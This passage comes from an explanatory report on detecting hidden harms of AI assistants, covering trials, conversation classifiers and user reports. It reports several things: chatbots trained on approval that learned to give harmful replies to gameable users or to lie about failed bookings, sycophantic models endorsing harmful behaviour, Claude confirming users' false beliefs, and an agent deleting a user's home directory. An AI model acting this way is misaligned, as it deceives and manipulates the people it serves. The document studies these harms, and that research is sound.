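Little of this would appear in an average, as an invented example shows. Suppose 70% of users approve of a chatbot's replies, and harmful replies raise approval to 90% among the 2% of users who are gameable. Overall approval rises from 70% to 70.4%, which looks like a small success. If 80% of the gameable users get harmful replies, 1.6% of all conversations contain them. Someone who read 100 random conversations would have a 20% chance of seeing no harmful replies.

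Published tests for sycophancy and toxic language also missed the harm. When 2% of users were gameable, training did not change the model's scores on these tests, probably because the tests lacked the cues that set off its harmful replies. Adding safety examples improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up three quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. But in a booking task, a model that would otherwise have learned to lie about failed bookings learned to talk users out of booking instead.

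These experiments used only simulated users. The researchers designed some of them to reward bad replies, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. The results show that training on approval can teach a model to target vulnerable people, but not how often this happens in real products.

Meta has since trained a model on the approval of real users, measured by "Love" reactions, the hearts that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). In a live A/B test, the version trained most heavily on these reactions received 28% more hearts, or about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100. Its helpfulness score, which came from a separate model trained on expert judgements, was 16% lower, and its safety score also fell.

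The model had become more cheerful and said goodbye more often, because people often attach a heart to a farewell. Sometimes it said goodbye repeatedly to a user whose messages made no sense. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Lonely or distressed people may well be more common in these conversations, but Han and colleagues didn't measure how users fared afterwards, so their test can't show whether the change harmed anyone.

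Otis and colleagues ran a trial that gave small business owners in Kenya access to advice from GPT-4 (cited in Shen and Tamkin, 2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*). Businesses that had been doing well improved, but those that had been doing badly got worse. The researchers could detect this harm because they measured business results, which don't depend on whether the owner liked the advice, and knew how each business had been doing beforehand.

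### Two studies in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, has measured an AI assistant's effect on patients' health as well as its users' opinions of it. The assistant, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a patient's record as the clinician writes it, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinical officers with three years of medical training provide most of the care and make the final decisions.

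In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly assigned half the clinicians at each clinic to receive the tool. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool (interval 7% to 24%), or about one fewer for every 18 visits. They also found 13% fewer treatment errors. Every clinician with the tool who answered a survey said it improved their care.

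The physicians saw only the written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. A clinician who gave the same care but recorded it better could therefore have received a higher rating. Two physicians who rated the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error. When the clinics phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no recorded answer. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physicians and helped write the paper.

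*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later randomised trial in the same chain, followed patients much more closely. It randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a diagnosis missed. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and a panel of doctors judged each reported event.

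The tool again improved the notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that the record contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and treatment plans improved about as much. But the trial showed no significant difference in treatment failure, which occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%; adjusted odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08). Patients in the two groups were equally satisfied. The tool would have looked like a clear success if Penda had judged it only by its effect on the notes.

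Better notes may have had little effect on patients because clinical officers often didn't follow the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw figures give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly worse with the tool, while the adjusted ratio of 0.77 suggests fewer failures. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but a likely reason is that the groups' patients came from different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients treated with the tool and 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. An invented example with two clinics shows how this could reverse the result:

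| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) | 35 of 3,500 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 106 of 5,000 (2.1%) | 95 of 5,000 (1.9%) |

Failures are rarer with the tool at each clinic but more common with it overall, because most of the tool's patients attend clinic A, where failures are common in both groups. The trial's statistical model accounts for differences between clinics, which largely removes this distortion. It also accounts for differences between clinical officers, which matters because one officer with many patients and an unusual number of failures can shift the raw rate.

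The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, although it doesn't show that the tool works. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the model that produced them pulls each clinic's result towards the average. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the other. These patients are a small share of the total, but there are enough of them to matter because the whole trial recorded only 196 treatment failures.

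### Diabetes risk and rare harms

One secondary result might be a harm. Officers with the tool were less likely to identify patients as being at risk of type 2 diabetes (odds ratio 0.88, p = 0.023). Agweyu and colleagues report about a dozen secondary comparisons and did not correct for multiple comparisons. If the tool affected none of those outcomes and they were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 46%. The diabetes result also wouldn't be significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It has the fourth-smallest p-value, after three results on the quality of notes, so its threshold is 4 × 0.05/12, or about 0.017.

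The result is still worth following up because it would be easy to check. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool had already identified some of these patients as having diabetes, which would move them out of the "at risk" category. If so, the total number recorded as either at risk or diabetic should be about the same in both groups. A lower total with the tool would suggest officers were overlooking people.

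Deaths and hospital admissions were too rare for the trial to estimate the tool's effect on them precisely. They affected 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it, and reviewers attributed none to the tool. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have cut the odds of these events by more than two thirds or almost doubled them.

Agweyu and colleagues call the assistance "safe" in their abstract, but in their discussion they warn against reading the results as evidence that it is as safe as ordinary care. They had not set a non-inferiority margin in advance, and they estimate that detecting a modest difference in deaths and admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. A configuration error also temporarily gave some officers in the comparison group access to the tool, and officers at the same clinic could pass on what they learned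 from it. Both problems would shrink any measured difference between the groups, whether the tool was helping or harming patients.

### Effects on learning, wellbeing and judgement

Fourteen days is also too short to show whether clinicians lose skill by relying on an assistant. Other randomised experiments have looked at effects on the users themselves. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) studied mathematics pupils at a Turkish high school, and Shen and Tamkin studied programmers. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked at wellbeing, as did *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the UK AI Security Institute. Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, March 2026) studied how people judge their own conflicts.

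| Study | Design | Headline measure | Second measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 pupils with an ordinary chatbot, a tutoring chatbot or neither | Marks on practice problems | Exam without AI | Practice marks rose 48% with the ordinary chatbot and 127% with the tutor. Exam marks were 17% lower after the ordinary chatbot and about the same after the tutor. |
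| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers learning a new tool with or without AI | Time taken | Quiz without AI | No significant gain in speed. Quiz scores averaged 50% with AI and 67% without. |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults using ChatGPT by text or voice for four weeks | Time spent with the chatbot | Loneliness, social life and dependence | People used voice for longer. Heavier users were lonelier, but they had chosen how much to use it. |
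| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 UK adults discussing a personal problem or their hobbies with GPT-4o for 20 minutes | Share who followed its advice | Wellbeing two to three weeks later | About 76% of those who discussed a problem followed the advice. Their later wellbeing was no different from the hobby group's. |
| Cheng and colleagues | Adults discussing a personal conflict with a sycophantic or less sycophantic AI | Ratings of quality and trust | Willingness to repair the relationship | People preferred the sycophantic AI but became less willing to make amends. |

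Bastani and colleagues found that an ordinary chatbot, which would simply supply answers, harmed pupils' learning, while a tutoring chatbot that gave hints based on teachers' advice did not. The pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the harm.

The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and took the quiz immediately afterwards. InfoQ (2026) reports that the gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to check what an AI has written. Scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Groups that asked for explanations, or made sure they understood the code it produced, averaged 65% or more, while groups that left more of the thinking to it averaged below 40%. But people chose how to use it, and dividing 26 people among six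 patterns of use leaves only a handful in each. The instruction to finish as fast as possible may also have encouraged them to delegate.

AI can also help people learn. In another randomised experiment, students who could use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test given straight afterwards. They had mostly used it to explain concepts.

Lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more, which could explain the results on heavy use from Fang and colleagues that have attracted concern. Their comparison of text and voice is stronger because they assigned participants to each at random. After adjusting for time spent, they found that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users. But the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day, while users of the more expressive voice averaged 6.2. Adjusting for something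 the intervention has changed can undo the balance that randomisation created, so even this result needs caution.

Luettgau and colleagues found that people act on chatbots' advice even when the problem is serious. Among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice. Discussing a problem temporarily lowered people's wellbeing, but by the follow-up they no longer differed from the group that discussed hobbies. A filter replaced any reply that looked harmful before participants saw it, so the trial can't show what effect those replies would have had. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one.

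Cheng and colleagues come closest to showing an assistant whose main metric improves because of the harm it does. They found that AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, and HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports that the models tended to go along even with harmful or illegal behaviour. In the experiments, sycophantic replies made people more certain that they were in the right, and people rated those replies as better. Soon after the conversation, the researchers measured what people said they intended to do, which may not match what they later did. People also don't accept everything a chatbot says, and *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few participants adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

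Some tests for hidden harms have found none. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support for the doctors who read the scans. Doctors detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. The investigators also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which would have been more common if the AI had led doctors to miss dangerous tumours. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, so screening with AI support passed a non-inferiority test. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the detected tumours would never have caused harm.

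Sánchez also describes a worrying result from colonoscopies done without AI. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine in colonoscopy. This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the patients could also explain the fall.

### Designing trials that could find these harms

Every participant in the trials by Fang and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues talked to a chatbot. Luettgau and colleagues could therefore compare getting personal advice from a chatbot with chatting to one about hobbies, but not with using no chatbot. In Fang and colleagues' trial, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly. They acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because they had no group without a chatbot.

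A control group that doesn't use an assistant is harder to arrange than a placebo group. Almost half the people in Fang and colleagues' trial already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, and many would continue even if researchers asked them to stop. Researchers can record how much each person uses any assistant, but they should still compare people according to the group they were assigned to, because those who follow an instruction to stop may differ from those who don't. To measure effects on skills, researchers also need to test people after taking the assistant away, as the mathematics and programming trials did.

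Tests could follow users for much longer. A company that keeps a holdback group on the old version of its assistant could send both groups the same short questionnaire after three months and after a year, asking about loneliness, sleep or conflicts with friends. The company would need to check that the people who reply are similar in both groups. If the new version flatters users, and those who enjoy flattery are more willing to answer, the new version will seem better for users than it is.

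As in the stroke example, recruiting more of the people at risk makes harm to them easier to detect. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable and that a new version raises their risk of a serious mental health problem from 10% to 20%. By the earlier formula, a trial needs about 200 vulnerable people in each group to have 80% power. A trial that recruited users at random would need about 20,000 people in total, while one in which half the participants were vulnerable would need only about 800. Luettgau and colleagues' trial couldn't have detected such a harm. If its nine groups were equal in size, the hobby group had about 256 people, of whom only about five would have been vulnerable.

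It is hard to justify deliberately exposing vulnerable people to an assistant that may harm them, and Luettgau and colleagues chose a single structured conversation partly for ethical reasons. If many vulnerable people already use an assistant that seems too flattering, researchers can instead randomly give some of them a less flattering version and see whether they do better. Nobody in the trial would face more risk than before, as long as the new version handles crises at least as well, which a monitoring committee could check during the trial.

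## Looking for harm in an assistant's conversations

Few users of an AI assistant will ever take part in a trial, but the company that runs it usually stores their conversations. These can show harms that don't appear in ratings, such as an assistant agreeing with a user's delusions. There are too many conversations for people to read, and most users wouldn't want an employee to read theirs, so companies use language models to do most of the reading.

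### How a model sorts conversations

Researchers can use a language model as a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. They write instructions that define a harm, describe each level of severity and give examples. They send the model these instructions with a conversation, and it returns a label. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025.

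The instructions leave a lot to the model's judgement. The model should choose "mild" if the assistant occasionally treats an implausible idea as having some merit, and "severe" if it tells a user that a government plot against them is real. The model must also consider what is at stake, how confident the assistant sounds and whether the user pushes back, and it must ignore role-play.

Having a large model read every conversation would be expensive, so a cheaper model first discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as requests for help with code. It kept 110,233 conversations, or about 7%. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the cheaper model discarded about 12% of the ones the large model rated as moderate or severe.

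Labels show how often a listed harm occurs, but not what typically happens in the conversations where it occurs. To find that out, Sharma and colleagues used Clio, an Anthropic tool that groups similar conversations without showing them to anyone. A model first writes a short description of the relevant behaviour in each conversation. Software then turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

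A method called k-means sorts the embeddings into a fixed number of groups. It assigns each embedding to the nearest of several centre points, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. A model then summarises each group, and the researchers read only the summaries. One summary described users who asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, apparently sent them almost unchanged, and came straight back for the next instruction.

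This protects users but makes mistakes harder to catch. Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that the summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations. K-means also puts every description into some group, so a harm that appears in only a handful of conversations can be grouped with more common problems and missed.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves alone. Suppose that a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, and that 0.1% of conversations are harmful. The table shows what happens in a million conversations, and what happens if the harm becomes twice as common:

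| | 0.1% are harmful | 0.2% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 1,800 of 2,000 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 4,995 of 999,000 | 4,990 of 998,000 |
| All flags | 5,895 | 6,790 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 27% |

Only 15% of the flags are correct at first, because harmless conversations are so common that even a 0.5% error rate produces thousands of false alarms. If the number of harmful conversations then doubles, the number of flags rises by only 15%, which someone watching a chart of flagged conversations could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

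If analysts know the classifier's error rates, they can work back to the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the first column of the table, this gives (0.005895 − 0.005)/0.895 = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is correct. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumed specificity. If analysts assume 99.45% instead of 99.5%, the estimate falls to 0.04%, and if they assume 99.4%, it is negative.

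Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of work. If people checked 10,000 harmless conversations and the classifier had flagged 50 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate would be about 0.36% to 0.64%. The true rate of harm could then be anywhere from zero to about 0.26%.

Checking the flags themselves is much more efficient. If people read 1,000 randomly chosen flagged conversations and find that 153 are harmful, they can estimate the overall rate of harmful conversations by multiplying that share by the flagged rate and dividing by the sensitivity. The interval for this estimate is about 0.09% to 0.11%. The readers still need to know the sensitivity, which means looking for missed harms among the conversations that the classifier didn't flag. They also need permission to read private conversations.

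In an A/B test, false alarms cancel out on average if the classifier makes the same errors on both versions of an assistant, and the difference in flagged rates is 0.895 times the true difference. The false alarms still add noise, so detecting a doubling of the harm rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 123,000 conversations per version, compared with 23,500 for a perfect classifier.

However, the classifier's error rates may differ between the two versions. Suppose the new version writes in a warmer style that the classifier tends to mistake for flattery, raising its false alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.6%. Flags would then increase by about 17%, slightly more than they would if the harm had doubled. Analysts therefore need to check a sample of flags from each version.

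### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about it are inaccurate, or if their value judgements or actions don't fit their own values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a chat log, so they mostly measure disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could lead to one of these results. They compare this to a doctor's influence over a patient, who relies on the doctor for treatment and for an understanding of the illness. That reliance creates the potential for harm even if the doctor always acts well.

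The classifier looked for three kinds of potential. Reality distortion covers cases where Claude confirms a false or doubtful belief. Value judgement distortion covers cases where users let Claude decide what is right or wrong, for example whether a partner is "toxic". Action distortion covers cases where users hand over personal decisions, for example by asking for complete messages to send to relatives. In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives roughly these rates:

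| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |

Rates varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, though a chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%. The share was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of conversations. Anthropic would therefore learn little from an overall average about the risk to people who ask for advice on their marriages.

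About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis. Moderate or severe potential was more common when users were vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. At the study's rates, an assistant that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

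Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had acted on Claude's guidance, often by sending a message it had drafted, and regretted it. The researchers think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret something may never return to say so.

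False alarms could also make these rates too high. The large model rated about 1,140 conversations as severe for reality distortion, roughly 1% of the 110,233 it read. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the harmless conversations it read, nearly all of those 1,140 would be false alarms. To check the model, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. The model chose the same level 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time, but the second figure counts it as agreement when the model chose "severe" and the person chose "moderate". A sample of 50 conversations is far too small to reveal a 1% error rate. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

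### Ratings and the trend over time

Anthropic keeps conversations longer if users have rated them, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The increase also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so more discussion of those subjects doesn't fully explain it.

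The rise came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it built up over several months, so the releases can't fully explain it. People may have become more willing to talk about personal problems. Better models may have made fewer simple mistakes, so that fewer people rated conversations because of them and personal conversations became a larger share of the sample. Newer models may also write in a way that changes the classifier's error rate. Sharma and colleagues can't separate the explanations they consider and don't attribute the rise to any one model.

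Users gave a thumbs-up in 79.8% of rated conversations. The rate was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. Timing might explain some of the gap, because the thumbs-up rate rose from about 76% to 84% over the period while flagged conversations became more common. But this effect is probably small. If conversations had been twice as likely to be flagged from June 2025 onwards, timing alone would give flagged conversations an expected thumbs-up rate of only about 80.6%.

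Ratings followed a different pattern when harm seemed to have occurred. Users who regretted acting on Claude's guidance gave much lower ratings than average, while users who had adopted false beliefs gave higher ones. Thumbs-down ratings can therefore help a company find harm that users recognise, but they are little help in finding false beliefs.

Some of the flagged conversations may simply have been helpful. Sharma and colleagues built a separate test from 360 invented conversations. Another model judged whether Claude's replies in them were disempowering. In one conversation, a tired user who hasn't eaten asks Claude to "just decide for me" what to do. The judge marked a reply as disempowering because it told the user to eat, take a break and then work for 45 minutes. It accepted a reply with much the same advice that ended by asking what sounded doable. Many people would prefer the first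 reply and not regret it.

Anthropic's preference model, which scores replies during training, also scored the direct reply higher. But across the whole test, choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were. Training with this model should therefore do less damage than training directly on thumbs-up ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but it wouldn't reliably remove the problem.

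The study covers one company's assistant and analyses each conversation separately. It can't follow a person across conversations, and it has no comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have fared better with a different assistant or none. Sharma and colleagues recommend user interviews and randomised trials to find out.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT based on its own classifiers. It had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives the approximate numbers in the last column:

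| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of users in a week | Share of messages | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes less explicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Readers can't directly compare these figures with Claude's, because Sharma and colleagues counted conversations. Someone who has 20 conversations in a week and shows signs of crisis in one counts as one flagged user in a weekly share of users, but as one flagged conversation out of 20 in a share of conversations.

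OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in how it measures them can greatly affect the results. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.07% of users without psychosis or mania would produce the first figure even if nobody had either condition. Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety work at OpenAI, objected in the *New York Times* that the company had given no earlier rates for comparison. Without them, nobody outside the company could tell whether the problem was growing or shrinking.

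Even an accurate rate wouldn't show how much harm ChatGPT does. It has hundreds of millions of users, so in any week some will be suicidal or psychotic for reasons unrelated to the assistant, and some may get useful help from it. Analysts need a comparison group, as they do for adverse events in a drug trial, and OpenAI could get one by randomly assigning users to different versions of ChatGPT.

### Finding changes that nobody listed

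A classifier can count only the harms that someone has specified in advance. If a company runs an A/B test and keeps the conversations from both groups, analysts can also look for other differences between the two sets.

One way to look for harm in conversations is to write a codebook, a fixed set of rules for turning each text into a few numbers that represent features such as its tone or main topic. Egami and colleagues (2022) recommend developing the codebook on one part of the data and estimating the effects on another, for the same reason analysts split the data when searching for subgroups.

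Modarressi and colleagues (2025) use a language model for the first step. It reads texts from both groups and suggests themes that seem more common in one, such as "urges the user to act at once". The researchers then test those themes on texts the model hasn't seen, and have people check that the themes describe the difference. This can reveal themes that nobody on the team had thought of, although the model may miss changes that are subtle or hard to put into words.

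Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes*, make the choice of what to measure part of the calculation. Suppose that a function *g* gives every text a score between 0 and 1, for example for how formal it is. If *Y*(1) is the text that would result from the new version and *Y*(0) the text from the old one, the effect on that score is

θ(*g*) = E[*g*(*Y*(1)) − *g*(*Y*(0))],

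where E means the average over the population. Analysts choose a set *G* of possible scoring functions, and the maximally contrasting feature is the one with the largest effect:

*g*\* = the *g* in *G* that maximises θ(*g*).

In an A/B test, analysts estimate θ(*g*) as the difference in average score between the two groups. The score has no name at first, so analysts compare texts with high and low scores to work out what it measures.

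The choice of *G* matters. If it contained every possible function, the best one would give a 1 to each text that is more likely under the new version and a 0 to all the others. That might separate the groups without showing what had changed. The answer can also depend on how the texts are turned into numbers, because some embeddings mix subject and style, while others try to isolate style. Wibisono and Wang report that, in tests on text and images, their method recovered prominent features that a treatment had changed.

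But the largest change may not be harmful. Suppose a new assistant uses bullet points in 90% of replies instead of 30%, and encourages people to stop taking prescribed medicine in 0.3% instead of 0.1%. The effect is 0.6 on bullet points and 0.002 on medical advice, so the method will find the bullet points. Analysts could look only at conversations whose first message mentions medicine, where the harm would make up a larger share of the text. They shouldn't select conversations by later messages, because the assistant's replies may have influenced those messages. Wibisono and Wang also describe a version of the method that lets the score vary with users' recorded traits, which could help when a change affects only some people.

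A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that produces many features instead of one. It converts an embedding **x** into a longer list of numbers **z**, then uses **z** to build a copy **x̂** of the original. Training reduces the error ‖**x̂** − **x**‖² while allowing only a few numbers in **z** to be nonzero for any one text. Because so few are nonzero at once, each number tends to represent a single recognisable idea. A language model then names the idea by comparing texts where the number is high with texts where it is low.

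Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are best at finding ideas nobody specified in advance. When researchers already know what to look for, simpler methods do better. In one evaluation of 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player, classifiers built on sparse autoencoders did no better than those built directly on the language model's internal activations. A company should therefore use an ordinary classifier to detect flattery and a sparse autoencoder to look for problems it hasn't thought of.

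To do this in an A/B test, analysts can compare how often each feature appears in the two groups. With 5,000 features, a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.00001. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would then take about 83,000 independent conversations per version instead of 23,500, which a popular assistant could collect quickly. Analysts also need to allow for the fact that conversations with the same person are not independent. Someone then has to decide which changes matter. In a network trained on speeches in the US Congress, one feature picked out complaints about inaction, and another picked out people named Katie or Kathryn.

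### What the logs leave out

A conversation log ends when the user closes the chat, so it may show that an assistant told someone to confront her sister, but not whether she did or whether the two are still speaking a year later. The sister's side may never appear. People who stop using an assistant because it hurt them also stop appearing in the logs, so harm can look rarer after they leave.

Some harms build up over many conversations. An assistant might mildly encourage a lonely user to stay at home once a day for three months, and a classifier that rates each chat separately could label every one mild or harmless. Anthropic says its current safeguards mostly check individual exchanges and may miss such patterns, and it suggests studying users over time. A company could link each person's conversations under a code and count how many were rated mild, but it would have to keep more private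 data for longer.

Providers often don't know users' ages, diagnoses or living arrangements, so they can't compare results by these traits. They can try to infer a trait from what users say, but this works only for users who mention it. If a new version encourages users to talk about their problems, more of them will appear vulnerable even if nobody's life has changed, so analysts should rely on traits recorded before the A/B test began.

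Research on the ethics of AI has tended to measure models and their output more than how people interact with that output. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 791 measures from computing papers and found that 57% assessed the model, 43% its output, and 25% how people interact with the output (some measures did more than one). They finished collecting papers in February 2024, so newer work on chatbots may have changed these percentages.

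### Reports from users and social media

Users can supply some of the information missing from the logs. A company could add a form that asks whether an earlier conversation led to something the user regrets, rather than whether they liked the reply. It could also open the form to relatives, who may notice a delusion that the user doesn't. Social media can reach people who would never write to the company, including those who have never used its product.

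*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava et al., 2026) searched 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out about 575,000 that described harm from AI or distress about it. It then extracted short phrases such as "API token leaks" from each post, merged similar ones in batches, and arranged the 20,000 most common phrases into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. Keeping only the most common phrases made the task manageable but may have removed rare harms.

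Many of the posts described ordinary annoyances, and the model classified 45% as user frustration. About 14% involved psychological distress. Some described problems missing from experts' existing list of AI risks, such as grief when a company discontinues or changes an AI companion. Complaints about AI agents, which can carry out tasks on a user's computer, rose steeply in early 2026. One person reported that an agent had deleted their home directory.

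Rare-event classifiers make the same errors here. Rowe and colleagues checked 50 posts that the model had selected and 50 that it had rejected. Of the selected posts, 35 were about harm, and the published figures imply that one of the rejected posts was too. They therefore report that the model found 97% of relevant posts. But the model rejected about nine posts for every one it selected. If one in 50 rejected posts was relevant, it missed about 100,000 relevant posts and correctly selected about 400,000, so it found about 80% of them. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single missed post.

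Analysts can't estimate how common a harm is among users by counting posts. Reddit's users are more often young, male, American and highly educated than the general population. Analysts could apply disproportionality analysis to the posts, but publicity would distort the results, as it does with drug reports. People who still believe a false claim that an assistant confirmed are also unlikely to report the confirmation as a harm.

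Posts are therefore most useful for suggesting what to look for. If several people describe an assistant urging them to cut off their families, the provider can add this behavior to a classifier's instructions, use the classifier to search its own logs, and compare how often the behavior occurs in different versions of the assistant.

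## Deciding what to do with a signal of harm

When an analysis suggests harm, someone has to judge how likely the harm is to be real and decide what to do in the meantime. The European Medicines Agency reviewed the malaria vaccine RTS,S favourably in 2015, but the World Health Organization (WHO) did not issue a general recommendation until 2021, partly because of three signals of harm in one trial.

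The trial ran from 2009 to 2014 at 11 centres in seven African countries. Investigators randomly gave two thirds of 15,459 infants and children RTS,S and the rest a different vaccine. RTS,S cut malaria by 56% over a year in children who were 5 to 17 months old at the first dose. *Safety profile of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children* and Klein, Shann and colleagues (2016), in *RTS,S Malaria Vaccine and Increased Mortality in Girls*, give the figures that caused concern:

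| | RTS,S | Control vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis, ages 5–17 months | 21 cases | 1 case |
| Cerebral malaria, ages 5–17 months | 43 cases | 10 cases |
| Deaths among girls, both age groups | 123 of 5,091 (2.4%) | 33 of 2,603 (1.3%) |
| Deaths among boys, both age groups | 95 of 5,215 (1.8%) | 55 of 2,550 (2.2%) |

### Checking whether a signal is real

Checking the data for mistakes first makes sense because it is usually quick. Two doctors may have reported the same case, or staff may have recorded the wrong diagnosis. In the RTS,S trial, the investigators hadn't planned to count cerebral malaria, so they identified it afterwards as severe malaria with a low coma score. Many young children where the trial took place carry the parasite without being ill, so a child whose coma had another cause could still test positive. But the trial was blinded, so such mistakes should have been about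 equally common in both groups and were unlikely to create the whole difference between them.

The signal could also be due to chance. If RTS,S had no effect on meningitis, each of the 22 cases had a one in three chance of falling in the control group, and the probability that at most one did is about 0.16%. That would be convincing for a single comparison, but someone who searched 50 independent outcomes in two age groups would have about a 15% chance of finding at least one gap this unlikely. The p-value for deaths among girls was 0.0006, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests but not for 100. Nobody knows exactly how many comparisons to count when analysts choose one after seeing the data.

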